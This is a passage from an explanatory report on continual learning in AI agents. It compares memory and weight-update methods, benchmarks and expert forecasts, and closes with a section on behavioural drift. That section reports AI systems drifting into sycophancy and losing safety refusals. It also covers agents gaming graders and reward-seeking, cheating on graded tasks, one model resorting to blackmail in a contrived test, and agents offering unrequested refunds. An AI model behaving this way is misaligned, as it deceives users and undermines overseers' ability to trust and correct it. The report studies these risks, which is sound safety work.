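When one model learned three skills in turn, self-distillation largely preserved the earlier ones, while supervised fine-tuning lost them as soon as training on the next skill began. Self-distillation depends on how well the model can use a demonstration. On science questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but better by four percentage points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. It took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. Student models also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from teacher models that had been given a text. The demonstrations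 came from experts, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work.

### Changing only a few memory slots

Another approach restricts which weights an update can change. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both learned in training. For each token, the layer finds the 32 keys that best match each of four queries and combines the corresponding values.

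Some slots hold general knowledge, such as grammar, so changing every slot that a new fact activates would still cause forgetting. The method therefore looks for slots that the new text uses often and ordinary text uses rarely. It scores slot $i$ by

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \ln \frac{|B| + 1}{n_i + 1}$$

where $c(i)$ counts how often the new batch uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose one slot accounts for 4% of the new batch's lookups but appears in 900 of 1,000 ordinary batches. Its score is 0.004. Another accounts for only 2% but appears in just nine ordinary batches, so its score is 0.092. The method would update the second slot and leave the first alone. It needs no signal that one task has ended and another has begun.

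The researchers taught the model 1,000 facts one at a time with the sparse method, updating at most 500 slots per step. They compared this with full fine-tuning and with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. The model's score on questions about other facts fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two.

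These tests covered factual knowledge, and it is less clear whether a skill such as debugging could be stored in a few memory slots. The model was also pre-trained with its memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) instead adds such layers to existing models and again reports little forgetting.

### A model that writes its own training data

The methods described so far determine how a model learns from its data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) also trains the model to prepare that data. Its system, SEAL, reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. An inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit and tests whether the copy can answer questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop trains the model to write more self-edits like the ones that helped most.

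The original 7-billion-weight model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised this to 33.5%, and adding the model's own untrained self-edits raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, the model reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with self-edits written by the much larger GPT-4.1. Most of the total gain therefore came from rewriting the passage and practising how to rewrite.

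In a second experiment, the model chose how to vary a few example puzzles and how long to train on them. The share of these choices, called self-edits, that led to a correct solution rose from 20% to 72.5%. The experiment included only puzzles that the model could solve after suitable training, and with the best settings chosen by people, it solved all of them.

SEAL chooses its own training data, but people control most of the rest of the training process. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a fixed template shapes the self-edits and a fixed procedure turns them into weight changes. The reward requires questions with known answers, which a coding assistant rarely has for a new document. Evaluating one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so evaluating five for each of 50 passages, one after another, would take two to three hours. SEAL also has no protection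 against forgetting, and its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell as it learned new ones.

### Learning from one user or one deployment

Wang and colleagues' OpenClaw-RL trains a model while people use it. Separate programs answer the user, judge earlier answers and update the weights, so nobody has to wait for training. The system learns from scores by reinforcement learning and from hints by self-distillation, in which the model with the hint is the teacher and the model without it is the student. Training becomes unstable when the two differ too much, so the system compares their most likely next tokens for each hint and chooses the hint with the greatest overlap.

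They tested it with a language model playing three users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The users never stated these preferences in their first message. The table shows the average number of sessions before the agent began a run of three in which it satisfied the user's preference from its first reply.

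| What the agent learns from | One model shared by all three | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Written memory (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Written memory (Cognee) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

With separate models, changing the weights was no faster than writing notes. The preferences were also simple to learn and check. For example, grading counted as detailed once it reached 100 tokens.

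*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin et al., 2026) provides similar learning through an ordinary chat interface, so an existing agent can use it by changing one line of code. Because a real conversation happens only once, CLaaS cannot compare several attempts as GRPO does. It instead stores each conversation and reuses it for several updates to a LoRA adapter.

In one test, an 8-billion-weight model had to follow complex rules while another model adapted its attacks to try to make it break them. Across 100 scenarios, the share of successful defences rose from 27.2% to 75.2% with self-distillation and to 49.0% with PPO. Showing the model examples from earlier scenarios gave only 24.1%. An automatic checker supplied the rewards, so the result doesn't show how well the system would learn from ambiguous human reactions.

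With one of the algorithms, performance improved as conversations were reused for longer, up to 25 updates. Beyond that, training became unstable because the stored behaviour no longer matched the current model's. Cursor avoids this problem by collecting fresh data for each update, which takes far more users than a single deployment has.

### When feedback improves a model and when it ruins it

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested the long-term effects of such learning by following 127 agents for between 14 days and a year. Most were copies of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights. Each agent attempted 30 tasks a day. At night it trained a LoRA adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted, along with recent lessons from earlier days. The first experiments used different judges for tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a requested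 product. The agents started at about 13 points out of 100.

| Judge | Average score after 14 days |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The agent itself, without the user's reaction | 27 |
| The agent itself, with the user's reaction | 23 |
| None (no learning) | 14 |

Agents that judged themselves without seeing the user's reaction reached 55 points after a week, then lost about half of those points the following week. In a separate year-long run, agents that judged themselves after seeing the user's reaction peaked at 52 points around day 6 and ended the year at 5. An agent that learned from the true outcome scored 61 after a year. Adapters designed to protect earlier learning didn't stop the decline.

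The agents learned little except to finish a purchase. At first they bought something in 19% of test tasks. After 14 days, those judged by the true outcome did so in 99%, while the worst agents had almost stopped buying.

Kongsilp then built a separate judge, a small frozen model that read the user's request and reaction but not the result. The second version of this judge scored attempts to help simulated users, who were often polite about failures. One user wanted a pair of loafers, but the agent bought nothing. The user replied, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the judge gave the attempt full marks. Three of five agents learned from such scoring errors on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 points, and never recovered.

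The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. After 14 days, four of five agents scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 reached with the true outcome. By day 60, these four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although no more than 10% of their lessons came from failed attempts. They had about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for agents that learned from the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few lessons caused the decline, because agents in an earlier experiment kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

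Reading users' reactions correctly doesn't help if the users can't see the result. In a customer-service test, simulated customers asked the agent to change bookings or orders but couldn't see the company's database. They therefore sincerely thanked agents that had failed, and 80% of the accepted lessons came from failures. Agents with 1.7 billion weights completed 23% of test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days.

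Learning only from true successes also lowered the overall score, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of these successes came from airline tasks, which the agents were already best at. Airline scores rose, but retail scores fell slightly, and scores on telephone support, which the agents never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. The tests were small, but they suggest that an agent can get worse at other tasks even when it learns only from true successes.

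Across 97 agents on WebShop, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This is partly circular, because an agent that has collapsed has mostly failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence, since all agents started at about the same level. Of 20 agents with a separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 points or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

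Wrong verdicts seem to do less harm in written memory than in weight updates. ReasoningBank improved despite many of them, perhaps because a bad note affects only the tasks for which the agent retrieves it, while a bad update can affect every task. The two studies used very different models and tasks, so the comparison is tentative. Kongsilp's users were also all simulated, and larger models may judge themselves better.

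### One model for everyone or one for each user

Separate weights would let Javed teach his own copy without competing with other users. Storing them takes fairly little space, because each user needs only an adapter. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical small LoRA adapter trains 65,536 weights instead of about 16.8 million. Training a small model also takes little hardware or time. Kongsilp's whole system fits on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and a night's training for the shop took about two minutes. Larger models need more hardware. CLaaS used two Nvidia H100 data-centre chips for its 8-billion-weight model, one to answer and one to train.

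Testing would be more expensive if each user had a separate model that changed every night. Cursor has at most about five new versions a day to check. With 100,000 such users, it would have 100,000 versions to check each day.

A single user also provides little evidence. Suppose 10% of a programmer's messages express dissatisfaction, and an update reduces this to 9.7%. To detect the difference reliably, a company would need about 160,000 messages from each version. At 50 messages a day, one programmer would take almost nine years to write enough for one version. Explicit corrections carry more information, but if an agent trains on only a few lessons a night, one misread reaction can make up most of that night's training.

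Shared weights let users benefit from one another's feedback, which may be why OpenClaw-RL needed fewer sessions with a shared model. But its three users gave the agent different kinds of work, so their preferences hardly conflicted. If two software teams follow opposite conventions, a shared model has to infer from context which one applies, and a harmful update affects both teams. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would pool feedback from people who work on the same code.

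## How well agents learn on the job, and whether they need to

Written memory and weight updates have both raised agents' scores, but mostly in tests with different models, tasks and feedback, so their gains can't be compared directly. A fair comparison must use the same model and the same tasks in the same order, and vary only whether the agent's experience is stored in written memory or in its weights.

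### Context, weights or both

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison using Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights. The comparison uses four streams of related tasks built from existing benchmarks: 22 faults in the Python library xarray, 21 file-management jobs in simulated apps, 22 measurements in a text-based laboratory, and 44 faulty queries to one financial database. All the tasks in a stream share an environment, so an agent that works out how the database is organised on one query can use that knowledge on the next.

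The agent made 16 parallel attempts at each task, each in a fresh copy of the environment, and only these counted towards its score. It then learned from the results, made one or two more rounds of attempts at the same task for extra experience, and moved on. The score for a stream of $N$ tasks is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the first 16 attempts at task $j$ that succeeded. At that point the agent has learned nothing from task $j$ itself, so a consistent lead over an agent that never learns has to come from earlier tasks.

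The agent learned through context by rereading full records of its earlier attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens, without summaries or search. Of the four rules tested for what to keep, the best kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding records once the space ran out. The agent learned through weights by training a LoRA adapter with either GRPO or self-distillation. Each figure below is an average over five task orders, and the rows with context use the best rule for keeping records.

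| What the agent learns through | Library faults | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights, by self-distillation | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Weights, by GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and self-distillation | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
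| Context and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Context alone added 20.6 points to the average. Adding weight updates with GRPO contributed another 2.2, which is not much more than the standard errors of the two averages (1.0 and 1.3). When the agent also kept records of failed attempts and stopped adding records once the space was full, GRPO added 6.3 points and improved the result in all 20 combinations of stream and task order. The evidence for using context is therefore much stronger than the evidence for combining it with weight updates.

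Rereading old records made the agent quicker but less careful. One task was to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people. In one attempt, the agent with context alone asked each of its user's three roommates for $31.25 and submitted its work. The agent also trained with GRPO calculated $29.75, read the requests back to check them, and then submitted. Ten of 16 attempts at this task succeeded with context alone, and all 16 with both. On the database, the agent with context alone increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. The agent with both also ran fewer queries at first, but the number later rose back towards that of the agent that never learns. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning corrects shortcuts that the records encourage, though they didn't test whether the extra checks caused the higher scores.

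Experience from one stream can also hurt performance on another. In a test that moved finished memories between streams, memories from each of the other three streams raised success on the library faults but lowered it on the apps.

The agent got more attempts and feedback than it would in most workplaces. A programmer who asks for a fix usually gets one attempt, not 16, and no grader scores it. The streams were also short, yet on the longest, the database stream, the context had room for only 15 to 19 of the 43 earlier tasks when the agent kept failures as well as successes. Only on this stream did GRPO alone score slightly higher than every context rule. The difference is well within the margin of error, but it is consistent with the worry that learning through context will fall behind training as experience accumulates. Mirtaheri and colleagues accept that longer streams, or a better way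 of selecting memories, could change how the methods compare.

Other comparisons have had different results. In the CLaaS experiment, where a model had to keep following its rules under attack, weight updates did far better than examples in the context. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite WHALE, a system that alternates between improving the program around a model and fine-tuning the model. Its developers found that which of the two limits performance depends on the domain. Mirtaheri and colleagues describe *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington and colleagues, July 2026) as the closest earlier study. It compared prompts, supervised training and reinforcement learning under one protocol, but updated the system between stages on curated data, so it is more informative about planned retraining than about an agent that learns from its own attempts.

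### Telling learning from ability

A strong model can do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each system twice, once with its history and once with a fresh start on every task. If $\bar r_{\text{history}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{fresh}}$ are the average rewards in the two runs and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average, the normalised gain is

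$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{history}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

A system that scores 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with its history, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%, because its score rose by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60.

The benchmark has six task sequences, covering software, radio monitoring, disease studies, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. Each has a hidden structure that a model can't know from its training. In the database sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more for using fewer. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

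The highest gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in context. Claude Code, a coding agent built on the same model, reached 23.9%, and the two are tied on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, which uses raw averages. A more capable model didn't necessarily learn more, since Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with its full history.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results mostly support this, with exceptions:

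| Model | Gain with full history | Gain with its own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the most relevant ones, gained 20.2% on GPT-5.4, matching full history. ACE, which edits its list of advice one entry at a time, gained 8.6% and cost $62.80 per run, against $18.40 for full history. But these sequences contain only tens of tasks. An agent that has worked for a year can't reread everything it has done, so it needs some way to select what to reread.

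Even the best system learned little in three of the six sequences (disease studies, software and poker). Systems commonly failed by forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. None of the tested systems updates its weights.

The *Continual Learning Exam* is closer to ordinary professional work but provides less evidence about learning. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five connected assignments, and an agent must pass each one to see the next. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes the team has missed, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks its security, and writes a notice for customers who have already bought the chips. Agents can carry notes and skills from one task to the next, but their weights stay fixed. An agent passes an assignment only if its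 work meets every item on a checklist, which averages 19 items for the first assignment and 37 for the fifth.

The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments with one submission each. When it could revise each failed submission once after feedback, it passed 47.7% and finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. The difference between the two runs shows the value of feedback and a second attempt. The exam's developers say that measuring the value of experience from earlier tasks would take another run in which the agent loses its memory before every task, and they did not include one.

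The program around the model matters in this exam. With the same six models and one revision allowed, two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, passed an average of 28.2% and 16.8% of assignments respectively. The difference could come from how they manage memory, plan or use tools. Scores on Epoch AI's game benchmark are similarly ambiguous. Each model plays eight practice games and then two that count, and its headline score is the better of those two. A high score could reflect either the practice or the skill the model started with.

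### Systems that can't read notes

A small network that monitors machinery can't understand written notes as a language model can, so new experience has to go into its weights or into a store of examples that the system uses directly. *ProDER* (2025) tested several methods for predicting power grid faults across five successive tasks, with new types of fault appearing over time. Elastic weight consolidation and distillation did only marginally better than training with no protection against forgetting. Simple replay reached an accuracy of 0.459 with 363 stored examples, about a quarter of the past data, and a version of replay that also preserves the network's old answers reached 0.558. Training on all the past data each time did better still.

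*Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) tested systems that find defects in manufactured products. One of them, DINOSaur, keeps its main network frozen and showed no forgetting on a standard set of product images. Another, PatchCore, used replay and forgot little. When the colours of the images drifted gradually, its performance on earlier tasks improved with further training. IUF also improved on earlier tasks, but its good forgetting score was of little use because it detected defects hardly better than chance.

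These results suggest that a frozen network with some stored experience can be a sensible design outside language models too. They don't show that this design would be enough for an agent that keeps getting new kinds of work, because the systems kept doing the same job while the faults, products or lighting changed.

### The dispute over what is missing

In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" for language models and expected it to last for years. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast several months later. By Patel's demanding standard, an AI video editor should know after six months what a good human editor would know by then, including the employer's tastes and what works for the audience. His median forecast for this kind of learning across white-collar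 work was 2032. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI cofounder, listed continual learning among several problems that would take about a decade to solve.

Two people at Anthropic were more optimistic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in summer 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher, predicted it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Neither remark included a method or a test.

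Others doubted that models needed a new way of learning. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argued that larger systems with more context would become indistinguishable from continual learners. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected skills and context to be good enough. He also argued that because companies release a better model every few months, a customer who has trained lessons into one model's weights must either repeat the training or stay a version behind. Written notes avoid much of this problem. At the simulated bank, for example, each model benefited from rules that the other had written.

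Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, expects a more fundamental change. Byrnes estimates that about 90% of the brain learns from scratch during life, while the other 10% is built in and steers that learning. An AI that worked this way would have no separate training stage, because it would learn in the same way throughout its life. Byrnes thinks it much more likely than not that people will eventually build one. If this is right, notes can extend what a trained model does but can't replace the process that gave it its abilities. Sutton similarly objects to assistants whose weights never change.

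Whether an agent needs weight changes to learn a job depends largely on whether the lessons can be put into words and found again when they matter. An agent can write down the functions of a new software library and look them up later. An editor's sense of timing may be harder to describe, but the agent could keep examples of good and bad cuts instead. Agents don't necessarily need weight changes just because people learn that way. To show that they do, someone would have to identify a skill that an agent can't acquire from records, however well it searches them.

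A small 2026 survey of AI safety researchers found little agreement. Nine people's answers were published, and not everyone answered every question. Five of seven thought agents capable of continual learning would probably not be widespread within three years. Four of six thought the first AI systems able to do most people's jobs would probably be such agents. The questions were about systems with lasting updates during use, and two respondents objected that this wording seemed to rule out a model that writes skills for itself. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as continual learning. With so few answers, the results show a range of opinion but can't support a forecast.

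### What frozen models have achieved

According to published accounts, the leading models' weights stay fixed during use. Transformer reported this in early 2026, explaining that Claude appears to remember a user because it stores information in a separate database. Later that year, the *Continual Learning Exam* described products such as Claude Cowork and Codex as using memory and skill procedures designed in advance, with the agent choosing what to keep. Outside researchers can't inspect the weights of a model that runs on a company's servers, so they depend on what the companies disclose. Cursor updates its model several times a day, but it does so by testing and releasing new checkpoints.

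Companies may prefer to keep a model's weights frozen because they can't predict what users would teach it, so frozen weights aren't proof that companies have failed to find a workable method for continual learning.

Long tasks provide a partial test of the 2025 claims. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave five models up to 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. Their average scores closely followed the curve

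$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time spent, $S_{\max}$ the level the score approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ the time at which it is halfway there, and $\beta$ how sharply it rises. For Claude Opus 4.8, $S_{\max}$ is 0.55, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is 0.8 hours and $\beta$ is 0.93. This gives a score of about 0.30 after one hour and 0.51 after twelve. GPT-5.5 has a higher limit, 0.60, but approaches it more slowly and reaches about 0.48. The limits are extrapolations, since nobody watched the models work for longer.

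Models can thus keep improving their results for hours. Some of the improvement may come from learning about the environment, and some from having more time to work. Separating the two would require a comparison like that of Asawa and colleagues. For example, researchers could restart the agent with its files intact but without the record of what it had tried.

These results count against the strongest version of the 2025 worry, that models without continual learning can't do long or valuable work. They are much weaker evidence about Patel's video editor, because a twelve-hour task fits in one session, or a few sessions with summaries between them, while the editor has to draw on six months of small corrections.

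On that narrower question, the evidence from 2026 is closer to Patel's view than to Douglas's. A system that achieves a quarter of the possible improvement, and sometimes keeps its first mistaken guess, has not solved continual learning in any ordinary sense. But stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, and they could score much higher. Mowshowitz was right about the method that products would use, and it is evidently good enough for a lot of work. A model that solves a hard problem after days of work may have learned through its weights, through its notes, or hardly at all, so results from unreleased models can't settle the question unless the developer says whether the weights changed during the work.

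## How a learning agent drifts

Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour or goals that accumulates over many updates and that nobody chose. Suppose the coding assistant refuses 99% of harmful requests, and each night's learning lowers that rate by 0.2 percentage points. A test with a few hundred requests would rarely reveal one night's change, but after 100 nights the assistant would refuse only 79%.

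Researchers know more about some causes of drift than others. A few studies follow agents through many updates, but most fine-tune a model once and compare it before and after, so any conclusion drawn from them about months of learning is an inference.

| Cause | How behaviour changes | Evidence from agents that keep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion of safety training | New learning alters the weights that refusals depend on | Some, from models that train themselves; most comes from single fine-tuning runs |
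| Flawed objective | The agent gets better at earning approval than at doing the work | Yes, in Cursor's Composer and in simulated workplaces |
| Unexpected generalisation | A narrow lesson changes behaviour elsewhere | Inferred from single training runs |
| Feedback loop | The agent's actions and notes shape what it learns next | Yes, mostly in simulations |
| Hostile input | Somebody plants material for the agent to learn from | Yes for written memory; single runs for weights |
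| Goal revision | The agent reconsiders its goals and stores the result | None; an argument |
| Spread of values | Agents copy values from one another through shared memory | None for values, though agents do copy practical lessons |

### Erosion of safety training

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by changing the same weights that hold everything else it can do. When an agent later learns from ordinary work, its loss contains nothing about refusals, so it can forget them as it can any earlier skill. Nearly every example of ordinary work shows the assistant doing what the user asked, so the model may also learn to comply more readily in general.

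Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To*. They fine-tuned two chat models on public collections of harmless instructions and answers, then gave the models 330 harmful requests. After training on one collection, the share of harmful answers rose from about 5% to about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from almost zero to 16% for a small version of Meta's Llama 2.

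Qi and colleagues found in a 2024 follow-up that refusals are so fragile partly because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins with "I can't help" will usually go on to refuse, but if later training shifts that opening slightly, little else prevents the model from complying. Chan's talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025 and 2026) treats such results as early warnings from a weak form of continual learning. In one of its examples, training on a small collection of web text was enough to turn gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, back into a "base" model, which continues a text instead of answering as an assistant.

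These were all single training runs. An agent that learns on-policy may lose less with each update because its behaviour changes less, but it makes far more updates than a single run does.

### Learning what pleases people

When the objective is flawed, the learning works as designed but the reward measures the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in the usual tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's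 behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

This was one update, and people reversed it within days. An agent that learns from approval every night would keep selecting for flattery. Suppose 20% of its answers flatter the user, users approve of 80% of flattering answers and 60% of the others, and each update changes the share of each kind of answer in proportion to its approval rate. The flattering share would rise to 25% after one update and 82% after ten.

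The Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency, covers this case and many others:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for any other, and $w$ is the approval rate. Dividing the covariance, 0.032, by the average approval, 0.64, gives the increase of 5 percentage points in the first update. The second term covers changes in the answers themselves and is zero in this example.

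*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to language models. The first term contains only a covariance, so a trait can spread without earning any reward, as long as it tends to occur in answers that are rewarded. If users like detailed answers and the detailed ones are also more flattering, flattery increases too. Traits that correlated with the reward grew this way in small models, although nobody had targeted them.

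Flawed rewards have already made some learning agents behave worse. Cursor's Composer learned to make invalid tool calls and ask needless questions, and Kongsilp's simulated agents deteriorated after learning from customers who thanked them for failed work.

### Why varied work might favour reward-seeking

More worryingly, an agent might learn to pursue the score itself. Such an agent, called a *reward-seeker*, works out what the grader will reward and does that, whatever the task. It can behave well as long as the grader rewards good work.

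Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a way to study how such traits spread. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies how training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers, who also include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, verified it on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

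An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows why the variety of training tasks could matter. In each attempt at a task, the agent either seeks reward by reasoning about the grader or uses a skill specific to that task. Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common, and both improve with practice. If 1,000 attempts are spread evenly over 10 tasks, each specific skill gets at most 100 attempts of practice, compared with two if they are spread over 500 tasks. Reasoning about the grader can improve with practice on every task, if what the agent learns about one grader helps with the next. In the simulations, reward-seeking could become the more common approach even if it was very rare at first, as long as the training was varied enough.

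The result depends on assuming that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. The model's author calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and wants experiments to test them. One reader objected that reasoning about the grader takes effort, and that an AI model that needs the specific skill anyway may do better by improving it.

Experiments with real models have given conflicting results. Apollo Research and OpenAI took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and trained them on invented documents about what the grader liked and what another authority, such as the users, liked. Copies from later stages sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints, and found no such effect. The two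 models were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers. Both experiments studied ordinary training before release. An agent at work would probably meet a wider range of tasks and graders, so the prediction from variety is particularly relevant to it, but it hasn't been tested there.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

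A model can also learn more from an example than anyone meant to teach. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model advised a bored user to try expired medications and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was the same, so the model must have learned something from what the answers implied about the assistant.

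Harmless material can have such effects too. In later work by some of the same researchers, a model was trained on 19th-century names for birds, and its answers on other subjects began to reflect 19th-century views, such as that women belong in the home. A coding assistant that works for months on one company's old programs also learns from a narrow range of material, but nobody knows whether or how this would affect its behavior elsewhere.

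In a 2026 study at Anthropic, Richard Qi and colleagues found a limit to this kind of spread. They trained a version of Claude, called "Hacker Opus", in the worst training environments they could find, including ones that encouraged cheating. It cheated on many kinds of graded task. But it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, however, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused. This limit may offer less protection to an agent that learns from ratings all day, because almost all its work is graded.

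Removing bad examples from the training data doesn't reliably remove bad traits. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated why a version of Google's Gemini was confused about dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Much of the cause was the "teacher" model that wrote its training answers. For some small sets of prompts, switching to another teacher's answers removed the behaviour, but leaving the prompts out did not. The researchers still don't know which features of the data carry these traits.

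An agent that trains on its own successful attempts is its own teacher. Keeping only the successes filters the data by result, but not necessarily by the character of the agent that produced it. This too is an inference, since each of these studies examined separate training runs rather than an agent partway through months of work.

### The agent shapes its own data

An agent's behaviour affects the data it later learns from. If the coding assistant handles small repairs well and large redesigns badly, its users will bring it more small repairs. It then gets more practice at these, and the gap widens. Chan gives this self-induced change in the data as a reason continual learning makes shifts in behaviour worse.

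*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows how far a model can drift in such a loop when it also sets its own reward. A version of Qwen3.5 with 2 billion weights answered 2,400 questions, mostly about itself. After each answer it chose a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and reinforcement learning made highly rated answers more likely. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, 30 times with each of two ways of asking for the rating, and every run ended differently. One model wrote loving messages to the universe, another became a party loyalist, and a third answered by praising its own "complete and well-structured draft". The untrained model always said that it was Qwen, but trained versions claimed identities from Llama 3 to the "Guardian Angel of China". Zhong calls this a toy project, and a small model with no outside feedback is an extreme case,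 but it shows that an agent can drift without anyone pushing it in a particular direction.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared more practical agents before and after the agents changed themselves. The researchers examined changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow separately.

Models that trained on exercises they generated themselves, including models from Absolute Zero, usually did worse on safety tests than the models they started from.

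An agent can drift because of what it stores in memory. A coding agent whose weights stayed fixed refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code at first, but only 54.4% after it had accumulated records of its own work. The records showed it completing one programming task after another, and it apparently continued that pattern. A customer-service agent had records in which refunds earned high ratings, so it began to offer refunds that customers hadn't asked for.

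Agents wrote tools for one job and then reused them in another where they were unsafe. For example, a tool that shares files through a public link is safe for a poster but not for a company's accounts. Agents behaved unsafely in about two thirds of these tests. They also mostly failed to recognise malicious code in tools they took from outside.

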